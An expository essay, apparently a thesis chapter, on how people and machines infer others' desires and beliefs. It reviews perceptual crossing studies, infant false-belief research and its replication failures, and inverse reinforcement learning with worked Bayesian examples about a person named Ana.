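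This objection succeeds against the original experiment. A timer that clicked at random intervals would also have clicked mostly on the partner, as later enactivists admitted. The shock machine is an imperfect comparison, though, because an outsider would have to set it up and it would need data on both players' positions. In the experiment, the players came together through their own attempts to find each other, and nobody needed to know where either player was. For machine design, this means that two simple searchers can do together what neither could do alone. But it does not make the interaction part of either player's judgement.

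Lenay and Stewart tried to get players to recognise the partner for themselves. They replaced the tap with three sounds (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell), one for each object, and changed the pairing from session to session. After two minutes, players had to say which sound belonged to which object. The sounds alone didn't reveal which object was which, so players had to notice how each object behaved. Twenty people did four sessions each and identified all three objects correctly in 60 of the 80 sessions. The success rate rose from 65% in the first session to 85% in the last.

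Overgaard and Michael accepted that interaction was a constituent of this achievement. But they thought interaction worked with individual processes rather than replacing them, because each player also had to process the sounds and draw the right conclusion.

### Asking the players to cooperate

Other enactivists thought the sounds made the task too easy, because a player could notice which moving sound came up more often. In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) went back to identical touches, this time from a small vibrating motor, and changed the instructions to tell players that they were a team and should help each other.

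Seventeen pairs each played 15 one-minute rounds, in which a player could click only once. The team won a point for each click on the partner and lost one for each wrong click, but did not learn its score until the study ended. Players knew that one moving object would not respond to them. The experimenters told them it followed a recorded path, but it actually copied the partner from 150 units away.

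Median accuracy was 92%. As before, players touched the partner much more often than anything else, but this no longer explained all of their success. The probability of a click after a contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the copy and 0.20% for the fixed object. The table compares the two experiments. A ratio above 1 in the last column means that something received a larger share of the clicks than of the contacts.

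| Experiment | Object | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 10 pairs | Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| | Copy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| | Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 2014, 17 pairs | Partner | 73% | 88% | 1.21 |
| | Copy | 13% | 9% | 0.68 |
| | Fixed object | 14% | 3% | 0.20 |

The biggest change is in the ratio for the copy. In 2014, players distinguished their partner from other moving objects. Even so, most of their accuracy came from the interaction. If players had clicked at random moments of contact, 73% of their clicks would still have been on the partner. Their own ability to tell the objects apart raised this to 88%.

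Turn-taking seems to have helped the players click correctly. Froese and colleagues measured how evenly the two players alternated between moving and keeping still in the ten seconds before a click, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.23 when both players then clicked correctly, 0.14 when only one did, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. Taking turns is a sensible way to test whether something is responding, because a copy can't time its movements to the player's.

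Froese and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that players shared in a single process of recognising each other. Both players clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 rounds, often within two seconds of each other. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect about 112 such rounds. Some of this excess may be due to some pairs being better than others, since team scores ranged from −1 to 27.

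The researchers also asked players to rate how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence when they clicked, from 1 for no experience to 4 for a clear one. The average rating was 3.11 when both players were right, 2.75 when only one was, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. The difference between joint success and wrong clicks was not quite statistically significant until the researchers excluded one unusual player, who had clicked correctly all 11 times but reported no experience of the partner each time.

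*The Feeling Is Mutual* (Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2020), a replication with ten new pairs playing up to 20 rounds each, gave a clearer result. Players clicked correctly 72% of the time. They reported a clear experience of their partner for 44% of their correct clicks when the partner was also right, but for only 20% when the partner was not. After the analysis accounted for joint success, a player's own accuracy made no detectable difference to how clear the experience was. The researchers had also predicted clearer experiences when partners clicked within three seconds of each other, as might happen if they were sharing one experience, but they found no clear evidence of a direct link.

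These results can be explained without a shared experience. If two players take turns well for a while, each gets good evidence that the other is there. Both are then more likely to click correctly and to feel sure about it. Joint success would therefore be correlated with clear experiences, because good turn-taking makes both more likely.

Interaction is still important in this explanation. The copy moved exactly as the partner did, so no player could have told them apart by studying movements alone. The difference was in how the partner's movements depended on the player's own, and a player had to act to detect it. In this sense interaction was part of how players reached their judgements in 2014, which is what Overgaard and Michael had asked for. It is much less clear that interaction replaced anything, because each player still had to register the responses and decide when to click.

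The perceptual crossing experiment is still in use. *ECSU updates (July 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes work on how an agent decides when to act. It reports that the timing of a decision in the experiment follows from the rate of the interaction, so no clock is needed. If so, individuals would do even less on their own.

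The bigger limitation for value learning is that players only had to find out whether someone was there, not what that person wanted, because the experimenters had told both of them to look for each other. A player who was wrong about the other's beliefs also couldn't do much harm. The experiment shows how two agents with a known common aim can coordinate without modelling each other's minds, but in value learning the machine has to discover the aim.

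### Waiters and first dates

Overgaard and Michael suspect that some interactionists are answering a different question. Theory-theory and simulation theory are meant to explain how people attribute mental states. Interactionists often explain how people interact, which may not require attributing any. For example, the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe points to the norms that govern much of social life. Drivers on a busy road expect one another to keep to the correct side because that is what drivers are supposed to do, and they don't need to consider what anyone is thinking. José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar point about social roles. Once we know that someone is a waiter, we know what to expect when he comes over with a menu.

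Overgaard and Michael accept these examples for the sake of argument, but they deny that mindreading is only a backup for when smoother methods fail. People on a first date, for example, watch constantly for signs that the other person is bored, upset or enjoying the evening. They do this because they care what the other person thinks and feels, not because the interaction has broken down. Gallagher and Dan Zahavi have suggested that when we want to know how people feel we usually just ask, but asking repeatedly on a first date would put the other person off.

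Schönherr (2016) goes further. He rejects the enactivist claim that we understand people we interact with through different mechanisms from those we use for people we only observe, and he argues that enactivists have no plausible alternative explanation of how interactions succeed. That last claim seems too harsh as a general verdict, because perceptual crossing has a good explanation that involves no beliefs or desires. But Schönherr is right that it would take much more to explain a first date in the same way. Overgaard and Michael also point out that damage to specific parts of the brain can selectively impair people's performance on social tasks, so social understanding depends at least partly on processes inside individual brains.

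Changing the question is a fault in a theory of mindreading, but it matters less for value learning. The builders of a household robot want it to help Ana, and if it could do that by interacting well with her, it would not matter that it never attributed a belief to her. Waiters serve hundreds of customers in roughly this way. The menu limits what people can ask for, the customer says what she wants, and the waiter brings it.

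Suppose a customer who does not eat meat orders the lentil soup, and the waiter knows that the kitchen makes it with ham. Both can play their roles perfectly, with a clear order and prompt service, and nothing goes wrong until the customer tastes the soup. To help her, the waiter has to notice that she believes something false about the soup and would not want it if she knew. Interactionists have good evidence that people can coordinate without attributing beliefs when they share an aim or when their roles settle what each should do. But they have not shown that people can do without attributing beliefs in cases like this one, where someone asks for the wrong thing because of a mistake.

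## What can young children do before they reason about beliefs?

Toddlers learn a great deal about what the people around them want. They fetch things, and they learn which parent will read the book again and what annoys their siblings. Yet most children fail the verbal false-belief task until they are about four. If toddlers have no grasp of belief, a good deal of value learning can happen without one. But some psychologists think children track beliefs from infancy, in which case toddlers' success is not evidence that value learning can do without a grasp of belief.

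### Telling whether someone is responding

In the double-video experiments, a mother and her baby sit in separate rooms and see and hear each other over live video. Murray and Trevarthen (1985) let babies aged six to twelve weeks play with their mothers, then switched the baby's screen to a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She was as lively as before, but she was no longer responding to the baby. The babies looked at her less and showed less pleasure.

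Babies may also have lost interest in the recording because they were tired, since it came second. Hains and Muir (1996) found that five-month-olds lost interest in a recording, but so did a control group who saw their mothers live throughout. Rochat and colleagues (1998) gave each period a fixed length and found that babies of two to four months reacted the same way to live and recorded mothers. Braarud and Stormark (2008), in *Sosiale ferdigheter hos små spedbarn*, reply that five months is too old for this kind of play, and that a fixed timetable can start the recording before mother and baby are fully engaged with each other.

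Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, added a second live period because a baby who was merely tired should not perk up when the mother comes back live. Seven of their ten babies became more cheerful again. Braarud and Stormark tested thirteen babies over five periods. In three of them, mother and baby saw each other live. In another, the baby saw a recording of the mother. In the remaining one, the baby saw the mother live, but she was responding to a recording of the baby. The babies preferred looking at their mothers in all three periods when they saw each other live, and in neither of the others. Braarud and Stormark repeated the procedure with 45 babies, and only the calmer half showed this pattern, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

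Babies notice small delays too. In *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, Henning and Striano delayed the mother's image and voice by one second, and babies of three and six months looked at her 42% of the time, compared with 58% without the delay.

Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) review this work in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* and find that the effect appears by four months of age, and earlier in some studies. The blindfolded players in the perceptual crossing experiments relied on the same kind of cue to find each other. A baby can use it to detect that somebody is there and reacting, but not to work out what that person wants.

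### Working out what someone is after

Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a wall to reach a large circle. They then took the wall away. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. A control group had first seen the small circle make the same jump with no wall in its way, so the jump had been pointless from the start. These infants did not look longer when they saw it again.

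György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this way of understanding actions the teleological stance. An infant who takes this stance relates an action to its goal and the obstacles in the way, and assumes that the agent will take the most efficient available way to the goal. She can then predict the action from the goal and the obstacles, work out the goal from the action and the obstacles, or guess that there is a hidden obstacle when she knows the goal and sees a detour.

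This calculation uses only states of the world, not mental states. The goal is a future state, and the wall is part of the present one. The teleological stance resembles Dennett's intentional stance with the beliefs left out. It works as long as people see their situation correctly, so it would mislead a robot about Ana's reach for the empty jar.

Researchers have also measured whether infants look ahead to where an action will end, with mixed results. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes an experiment in which 11-month-olds watched a hand grasp one of two toys. When the experimenters swapped the toys and the hand began to move, the infants looked towards the same toy in its new place. But in a later replication attempt, children aged one to three expected the hand to follow its old path. The evidence is firmer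 for toddlers watching a simple chase. Zimmer and her colleagues filmed 125 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months at home through webcams, and found that they looked ahead to where a cartoon animal would go to catch another.

Infants might also care whether one agent helps another to reach its goal. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of the two, nearly all of them chose the helper. The result seemed unusually clear for a study of babies, though it came from fewer than thirty of them. Lucca and colleagues (2025) coordinated a replication in 37 laboratories. The final analysis included 567 infants aged about five to ten months, and 49% chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. Infants might still understand what the climber was trying to do, even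 if they don't prefer whoever helps it.

### Other people's tastes, other people's problems

A child using the teleological stance can work out what someone is trying to get, but not whether they like it. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested 159 children aged 14 or 18 months. A woman tasted crackers and raw broccoli, looking delighted with one and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for some. Most of the children preferred crackers themselves. When the woman had preferred broccoli, the 14-month-olds still tended to give her crackers, whereas most of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli.

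An 18-month-old might have linked the broccoli with the woman's smile without thinking about her desires. That would be enough for value learning here, since a robot that learned which foods made Ana smile would bring her the right ones. The younger children seem to have made their mistake by using their own taste as a guide to the woman's, as simulation theorists would expect of a beginner.

At 18 months children also help with practical problems. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children with scenes in which an adult needed help. For instance, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cupboard with his arms full of magazines. In matching scenes where he had no problem, he threw the peg down on purpose or bumped into the cupboard while doing something else. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and on six of the ten tasks they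 helped more often when the adult had a problem. They usually helped within seconds, before he had looked at them or said what was wrong.

So toddlers can infer what a stranger wants from a single failed action and help without being asked or rewarded. But the man who couldn't reach the peg had no false beliefs. He knew where it was, so a child had to consider only his goal and the obstacle.

In some settings, children of this age also take account of what people know. Zimmer cites experiments in which one-year-olds gave information to an adult who lacked it, but not to one who already had it. In others, they recognised that an object familiar to them was new to someone else if they had been playing with that person, but not if they had only watched from the side. Interactionists can fairly cite this result in their favour, because the children seem to have picked up information by taking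 part that they missed as onlookers. But that information was about what another person had and hadn't experienced.

### Passing at four

The first false-belief test for children, by Wimmer and Perner (1983), had the same plot as the story of Sally's marble, and none of the three-year-olds passed it. In a later test, children opened a tube of Smarties, found a pencil, and had to say what a friend who had not looked inside would think it contained. Three-year-olds found this hard too. According to Zimmer, a meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues (2001) found that fewer than 20% of children answer false-belief questions correctly at two and a half, and about half do at three and a half. These results have been replicated many times.

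Clements and Perner (1994) told children a story about a mouse called Sam, whose home has two exits with a box in front of each. Someone moves Sam's cheese from one box to the other without his knowledge. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports that most young three-year-olds in the study looked at the exit by the original box when they heard that Sam was coming for his cheese, but named the other exit when the experimenter asked where he would come out. Children under three neither looked at nor named the exit by the original box.

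This left two possibilities. A precursor to understanding belief might begin at about age three to guide where children look, or it might have been present much earlier and the experiments had been too complicated to detect it.

### Did infants understand all along?

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) thought they had found evidence that 15-month-old infants understand false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without her seeing. When she had missed the move, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy, as though they had expected her to act on her false belief.

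Simpler explanations are possible. The infants may have learned a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The scene in which the hand went to the new place may have differed more in colour and movement from what they had just watched. Or they may have understood that the woman did not know where the toy was and expected her to get it wrong, without attributing any particular belief to her. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass several tests of this kind by tracking only knowledge and ignorance.

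Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) designed an experiment to answer the last objection. Children of 25 months saw a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet bear put a ball in a box, the windows lit up with a chime, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. The test came after two such scenes. Half of the children saw the bear put the ball in the left box and then move it to the right box while the woman watched. The others saw her turn away before the move. In both versions, the bear then removed the ball while her back was turned. She turned round again and the windows lit up.

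The woman should reach to the right if she had seen the move and to the left if she had missed it. A child who always looked at the ball's first location, or always at its last, would get only one version right. Since the ball was gone, the child's own knowledge of where it was gave no reason to look at either window. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and analysed the 20 who, in the second practice scene, had looked at the correct window before the woman reached. Most of these looked first at the window that fitted the woman's belief.

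Schuwerk and colleagues filmed close copies of the scenes and ran two experiments. For *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed the original films to 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. Their team included Southgate and Csibra. The table shows how many people looked first to the correct side in the test.

| Experiment | Participants | Tested | Analysed | Correct |
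|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, 2007 | 25 months | 36 | 20 | Most |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first | 2 to 3 years | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second | 25 months | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second | Adults | 115 | 54 | 36 |
| Kampis and colleagues | 25 months | 160 | 49 | 22 |

Across the replications, 35 of the 86 young children looked to the correct side first, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Adults did better, although the analysis excluded more than half of those tested.

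The results from Kampis and colleagues do not show that two-year-olds can't track false beliefs. The test can reveal what children think about beliefs only if it gets them to look ahead to what the woman will do, and it did not. Of the 90 toddlers who paid enough attention, only 49 looked at the correct side in the second practice scene, where the woman knew exactly where the ball was. The original 2007 experiment may have had the same weakness. In that study, 20 of 31 children passed the practice scene, and random looking would produce a result at least that good about 7% of the time. Kampis and colleagues concluded that neither the original finding nor their failure to replicate it should be used as evidence about whether two-year-olds attribute false beliefs.

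Another reason for caution is that the method can miss an ability even in adults, so it can certainly miss one in toddlers. In a variant by Wang and Leslie (2016), the ball stayed in the second box, and adults no longer looked ahead to where the mistaken woman would reach, though any of them could surely have said where she would go.

### Going back a step

After several failures like these, a large group of laboratories called ManyBabies 2 set out to build a better test, starting with something easier than false belief. Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, uses this project to argue that failed replications can advance a field if they lead researchers to improve their methods. Participants watched a cartoon chase in which one character hid from another, and the chaser only sometimes knew where. Zimmer, who took part in the project, reports the 2025 results. The 703 adults looked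 ahead to the hiding place when the chaser knew about it, and showed no such preference when he did not. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked towards the hiding place in both cases.

Toddlers looked at the hiding place more when the chaser was ignorant, which is not explained by their assuming that everyone knows what they know. Zimmer suspects that differences in timing between the two cartoons, or the effort of following them, contributed to this result. This is plausible, since younger children seem to distinguish between people who know something and people who don't when they meet them in person. Still, the largest study so far, which did not test false belief, found no sign that toddlers use even simple knowledge or ignorance to predict what a character on a screen will do.

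The other evidence from infants is mixed. Zimmer lists two failed replications of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, one of them by Powell and colleagues, and a meta-analysis by Barone and colleagues (2019) that found signs of publication bias, with small studies more likely to be published if they had large effects. But in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019) had one woman tell another, who had not seen the ball being moved, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants then looked longer if the second woman reached for the ball's old location. They did not do this when the first woman said only "The ball and the cup!" The rule that people look for things where they last saw them can't explain this, because the second woman had not seen the ball in the cup.

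*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports an odder positive result. In the study, 16-month-olds extended one person's belief about an object's location to a new person who had seen nothing. Whatever the infants were tracking, they did not tie it to a particular person. A robot that did the same could not distinguish Ana's beliefs from her flatmate's.

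### Helping someone who is mistaken

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) ran an experiment that is much closer to value learning than measuring looking times is. A man put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box and locked both. The man then tried and failed to open the box he had used, which was now empty. An 18-month-old who knew how to work the locks had the chance to help him.

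If the man had seen the move, he presumably wanted to open the empty box for some reason, so the helpful thing was to open it for him. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the toy, so the helpful thing was to get it from the other box. He acted the same way in both cases, and only his beliefs differed. A robot faces the same problem when Ana reaches for the jar. Buttelmann and colleagues found that 18-month-olds tended to give the man the right kind of help in both cases.

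This result would be the best evidence that toddlers use beliefs to infer what people want if it were secure, but Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) could not replicate it at the same age. Priewasser and colleagues (2018) argued that teleological reasoning could explain the children's help without any understanding of belief. A child might also fetch the toy because she realises that the man does not know where it is, which again requires her to understand ignorance but not false belief.

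The difference between ignorance and false belief hardly matters for the child, because a man who does not know where his toy is and a man who wrongly thinks it is in the first box need the same help. A robot could often help in the same way. If it notes that Ana has not seen the jar since her flatmate emptied it, it can tell her that the jar is empty. This approach would go wrong when the robot needs to know what Ana mistakenly believes. If she throws away a full jar, it helps to know that she thinks it is empty, not just that she doesn't know something about it.

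*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports that toddlers judge a would-be helper by what he intended, even when his attempt fails because he has a false belief about where a toy is. Infants' preference for helpers failed to replicate in a study across 37 laboratories, so this result also needs a large replication before it can be given much weight.

### A cheaper way to track beliefs

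Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for dealing with beliefs. One develops early and is fast but inflexible, and infants and adults use it without effort. The other develops at about four with the help of language and self-control. It is slow and takes effort, but it can handle any belief a person can put into words. On this account, three-year-olds look at the right exit because they have the first system, but name the wrong exit because they still lack the second.

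The early system records what Butterfill and Apperly call registrations, rather than beliefs as such. A registration links a person to an object and the place where that person last encountered it. It leads children to expect the person to act as if the object were still there, which is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble.

A system of registrations should also fail when someone mistakes one object for another, because registrations link people to objects but leave out how people think of those objects. Suppose Ana's jar of coffee is on the shelf and her flatmate has left an identical one on the table. Ana sees the jar on the table and mistakes it for hers. The system records her jar on the shelf and the flatmate's on the table, so it predicts that she will go to the shelf for her coffee. To predict that she will take the jar on the table, it would have to represent her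 as thinking that the jar is hers. Consistent with this, Low and Watts (2013) reported that children's and adults' anticipatory looks were correct when someone was wrong about an object's location, but not when someone was wrong about which object it was.

The proposal explains a good deal, but its evidence for the early system comes largely from the looking experiments, whose results have since been called into question. If infants do not reliably look to where a person's beliefs would lead that person to act, there is less behavior for the early system to explain.

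A machine could use this design, however, even if infants do not. A table of who last saw what and where is easy to maintain and would prevent many of the robot's mistakes about Ana's coffee. It is also a built-in representation of a mental state. It would not have helped the waiter whose customer ordered soup without knowing that it contained ham, because her mistake was about the soup's ingredients, not its location.

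### Plenty of company, few words for thoughts

If taking part in social life were enough to teach people about false beliefs, adults with decades of social experience should understand them well. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested this in Nicaragua, where deaf children had mostly lived apart until special schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The children had no common language, so the first pupils created a fairly simple sign language with few signs for thinking and knowing, which later pupils made richer.

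Pyers and Senghas gave both groups a false-belief test that needed almost no language, in which participants completed picture stories. The first group, by then adults mostly in their twenties, did worse than the second group, who were about ten years younger and used more signs for mental states. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs, and their scores had improved.

The groups were small, and something other than learning the signs may also have helped, such as more conversation with the younger signers. But findings with hearing children support the same conclusion. Zimmer reports that the mental-state words children use at two and a half predict how well they understand minds at four, and that training with such words improves children's understanding of knowledge and ignorance before age three.

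Both sides of the debate about interaction can cite the Nicaraguan result. The older signers had friends and managed their lives among other people, but did badly on a test that hearing five-year-olds pass, so much of social life must not require reliable reasoning about false beliefs. Yet twenty-odd years of social life had not taught them to reason this way reliably. Interaction seems to have been enough for getting along with people, while conversation about thoughts seems to have added the ability to predict what someone with a false belief will do. A machine that learned only by doing things alongside people might have the same limitation as the older signers.

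### Learning from people like oneself

Children respond to other people's goals long before psychologists can reliably show that they take account of false beliefs. At 18 months, they can infer goals from failed actions, can probably learn that someone's tastes differ from their own, and help without being asked. This counts as value learning, and on present evidence it may not involve representing false beliefs. But psychologists have not shown that toddlers lack such representations, and nobody yet understands the process that a machine modeled on toddlers would have to copy.

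Toddlers also have many experiences that a machine lacks, such as being hungry or cold, or dropping things. A child who sees a man straining to reach a clothes peg has strained to reach things herself, so she hardly needs to consider other explanations for what he is doing. Children can often use their own needs to narrow down what someone else wants, but this can fail when the other person's preferences differ from theirs. In the broccoli experiment, younger children offered the experimenter the food they liked themselves, even though she had shown that she preferred broccoli.

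Young children depend heavily on the people they learn from to adapt to them and correct their mistakes. Terrace and colleagues describe a study of 132 mothers and their four-month-olds in which each adjusted to the other from second to second, but the mothers adjusted more. Parents keep adjusting for years, naming what a child is already looking at, guessing what she means and correcting her mistakes. They also keep knives out of reach. A toddler who misreads Ana and brings her an empty jar does no harm, because Ana does not depend on the toddler for coffee. But people who let a machine order their shopping or manage their money rely on it to interpret their wishes correctly when they are not there to correct it.

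## Where do beliefs and desires enter inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) calculates what people want from what they do. The reward function corresponds to desire. Belief is harder to find in the equations because the usual version assumes that people are right about their situation.

### The standard calculation

Most IRL methods model a person's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Ana's kitchen, a state might consist of where she is standing and where the coffee is. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

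The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there.

A perfectly rational Ana would always take the action with the highest Q. Since real people are less consistent, most researchers assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses better options more often:

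P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions she could take. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably she picks the best one. When β is 0, she chooses at random. When β is 2 and she has two options whose values differ by 1, she picks the better one about 88% of the time.

Bayes' rule then runs the calculation backwards, from her actions to her reward function:

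P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. It multiplies this prior by the probability of each observed action under that reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Economists independently reached nearly the same formulas, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they interpret the randomness differently. In Bayesian IRL, an unlikely action is a mistake. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because they know things that the observer does not. So when Ana does something odd, the same equation can mean that she made a mistake or that she knows something the robot does not.

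The method works well in some settings. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that its recommended routes improved by 16–24%. They also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by imitation failed completely, but one that had learned a transferable reward function developed a new way of crawling. Neither result required modelling false beliefs, because travellers mostly know the roads they use and the simulated ant has no mistaken beliefs about its legs.

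### Where the beliefs are

In these formulas, Ana could be wrong about the state s, such as what is in the jar, or about the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), for instance if she thinks that a faulty kettle still works. Standard IRL uses the true values for both, which assumes that she knows them. Economists call the assumption about the probabilities rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

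The learner assumes that Ana's beliefs are true partly because there are otherwise too many unknowns. Suppose she has three possible actions in each of ten states. Her policy contains 20 independent numbers, two for each state, because the three probabilities must add up to one. Her reward function contains 30 numbers, and her beliefs about what each action does contain another 270. Even perfect knowledge of her policy could not determine them all. If her beliefs are assumed to be true, the learner has only the reward function left to find.

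Beliefs can also be inferred from known desires. In a study of professional tennis players cited by Rawat and Rust, economists treated the reward as known, since a server presumably wants to win the game, and worked out what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Behaviour constrains beliefs and desires together, so the more a learner knows about one, the more it can find out about the other. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the case where an agent's beliefs about the world are uncertain too. Several sets of beliefs can fit everything the agent has done, so the paper examines which actions it might still take when circumstances change.

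Even if Ana's beliefs are all true, her behaviour does not reveal exactly what she wants. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this point to the paper in which Ng and Russell introduced IRL. A reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it will always fit perfectly, but it means only that she likes doing whatever she does. Another reward function might give her points for reaching the cupboard and take them away when she leaves. Until someone moves the coffee, this function fits her behaviour as well as one that rewards only the coffee.

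This mistake can make an agent perform much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which a learner assigns reward to states because they are useful steps towards a goal. An agent that maximised this learned reward would average −1 per step under the true reward, although a better policy would have earned a positive amount. A robot that made this mistake might keep Ana standing at the cupboard.

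Watching someone act in different environments helps determine their reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine it up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. But this works only if the person knows how each environment behaves.

### An apple, a biscuit and two boxes

Suppose Ana puts an apple in the left box and a biscuit in the right one, then goes out. While she is away, her flatmate swaps them. Ana comes back and opens the left box, which now holds the biscuit. To infer which one she wanted, we need to know whether she believed the apple was still there.

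Suppose β is 2, the item she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other item is worth 0. Before she acts, the learner assigns equal probability to her wanting either item.

Suppose the learner assumes she knows where everything is. If she wanted the biscuit, she would open the left box with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If she wanted the apple, she would open it only by mistake, with probability about 12%. The priors are equal, so after seeing her open the left box, the learner assigns a probability of about 12% that she wants the apple.

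Another learner uses the fact that Ana was out during the swap to assign a 90% probability to her still believing that the apple is on the left. It evaluates four possibilities.

| Ana wants | Ana's belief | Prior | Chance of opening left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Outdated | 45% | 88% | 79% |
| Apple | Correct | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| Biscuit | Outdated | 45% | 12% | 11% |
| Biscuit | Correct | 5% | 88% | 9% |

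The first two rows add up to about 80%, so this learner infers that she probably wants the apple. Both learners observed the same action and used the same rule for how people choose.

More data would make the first learner worse. If the same thing happened on five separate days, the learner would put the odds that Ana prefers biscuits at about 22,000 to 1. Random slips cancel out over time, but Ana makes the same mistake each time, and Boltzmann-rationality does not allow for an error that people make more often than not.

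The second learner's advantage comes entirely from the 90% probability it gave to one of Ana's two possible beliefs. If it had given both equal weight, it would have learned nothing about what she wanted from seeing her open the left box. The action also leaves the probability of her belief at 90%, so the learner has to get that figure from elsewhere, in this case from knowing what Ana saw and when she left.

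Her next move is more informative. Suppose she sees the biscuit, leaves it and opens the right box. She now knows where both items are. If we ignore the effort of opening another box, the second learner's probabilities that she wants the apple and that she started with the outdated belief both rise to about 97%. The first learner only returns to a 50% probability that she wants the apple, because it counts her first action as evidence for the biscuit and her second as equally strong evidence for the apple.

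### Inferring both at once

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) proposed that people understand actions in roughly this way, by assuming that others plan rationally and working back from an action to the mental states behind it. Their *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) applied the idea to inferring beliefs and desires together.

The fullest test is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this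 conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it in the far spot, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

The model treats the student as someone who can see only part of his world and who updates his beliefs as he walks. For a single action, it multiplies four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

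The last term is the observer's starting assumption. The others describe what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and what he does as a result. Each step takes a little effort, so walking round the building is evidence that he hoped for something better there.

Sixteen people watched animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially believed was in the far spot. In another experiment, 176 people knew someone's preferences among three food carts, watched how that person searched for lunch, and inferred where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

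| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes true beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes true beliefs could hardly have predicted the belief ratings. But it also did worse on desires, because it could not explain why a student who knew the Mexican truck was missing would go to look for it.

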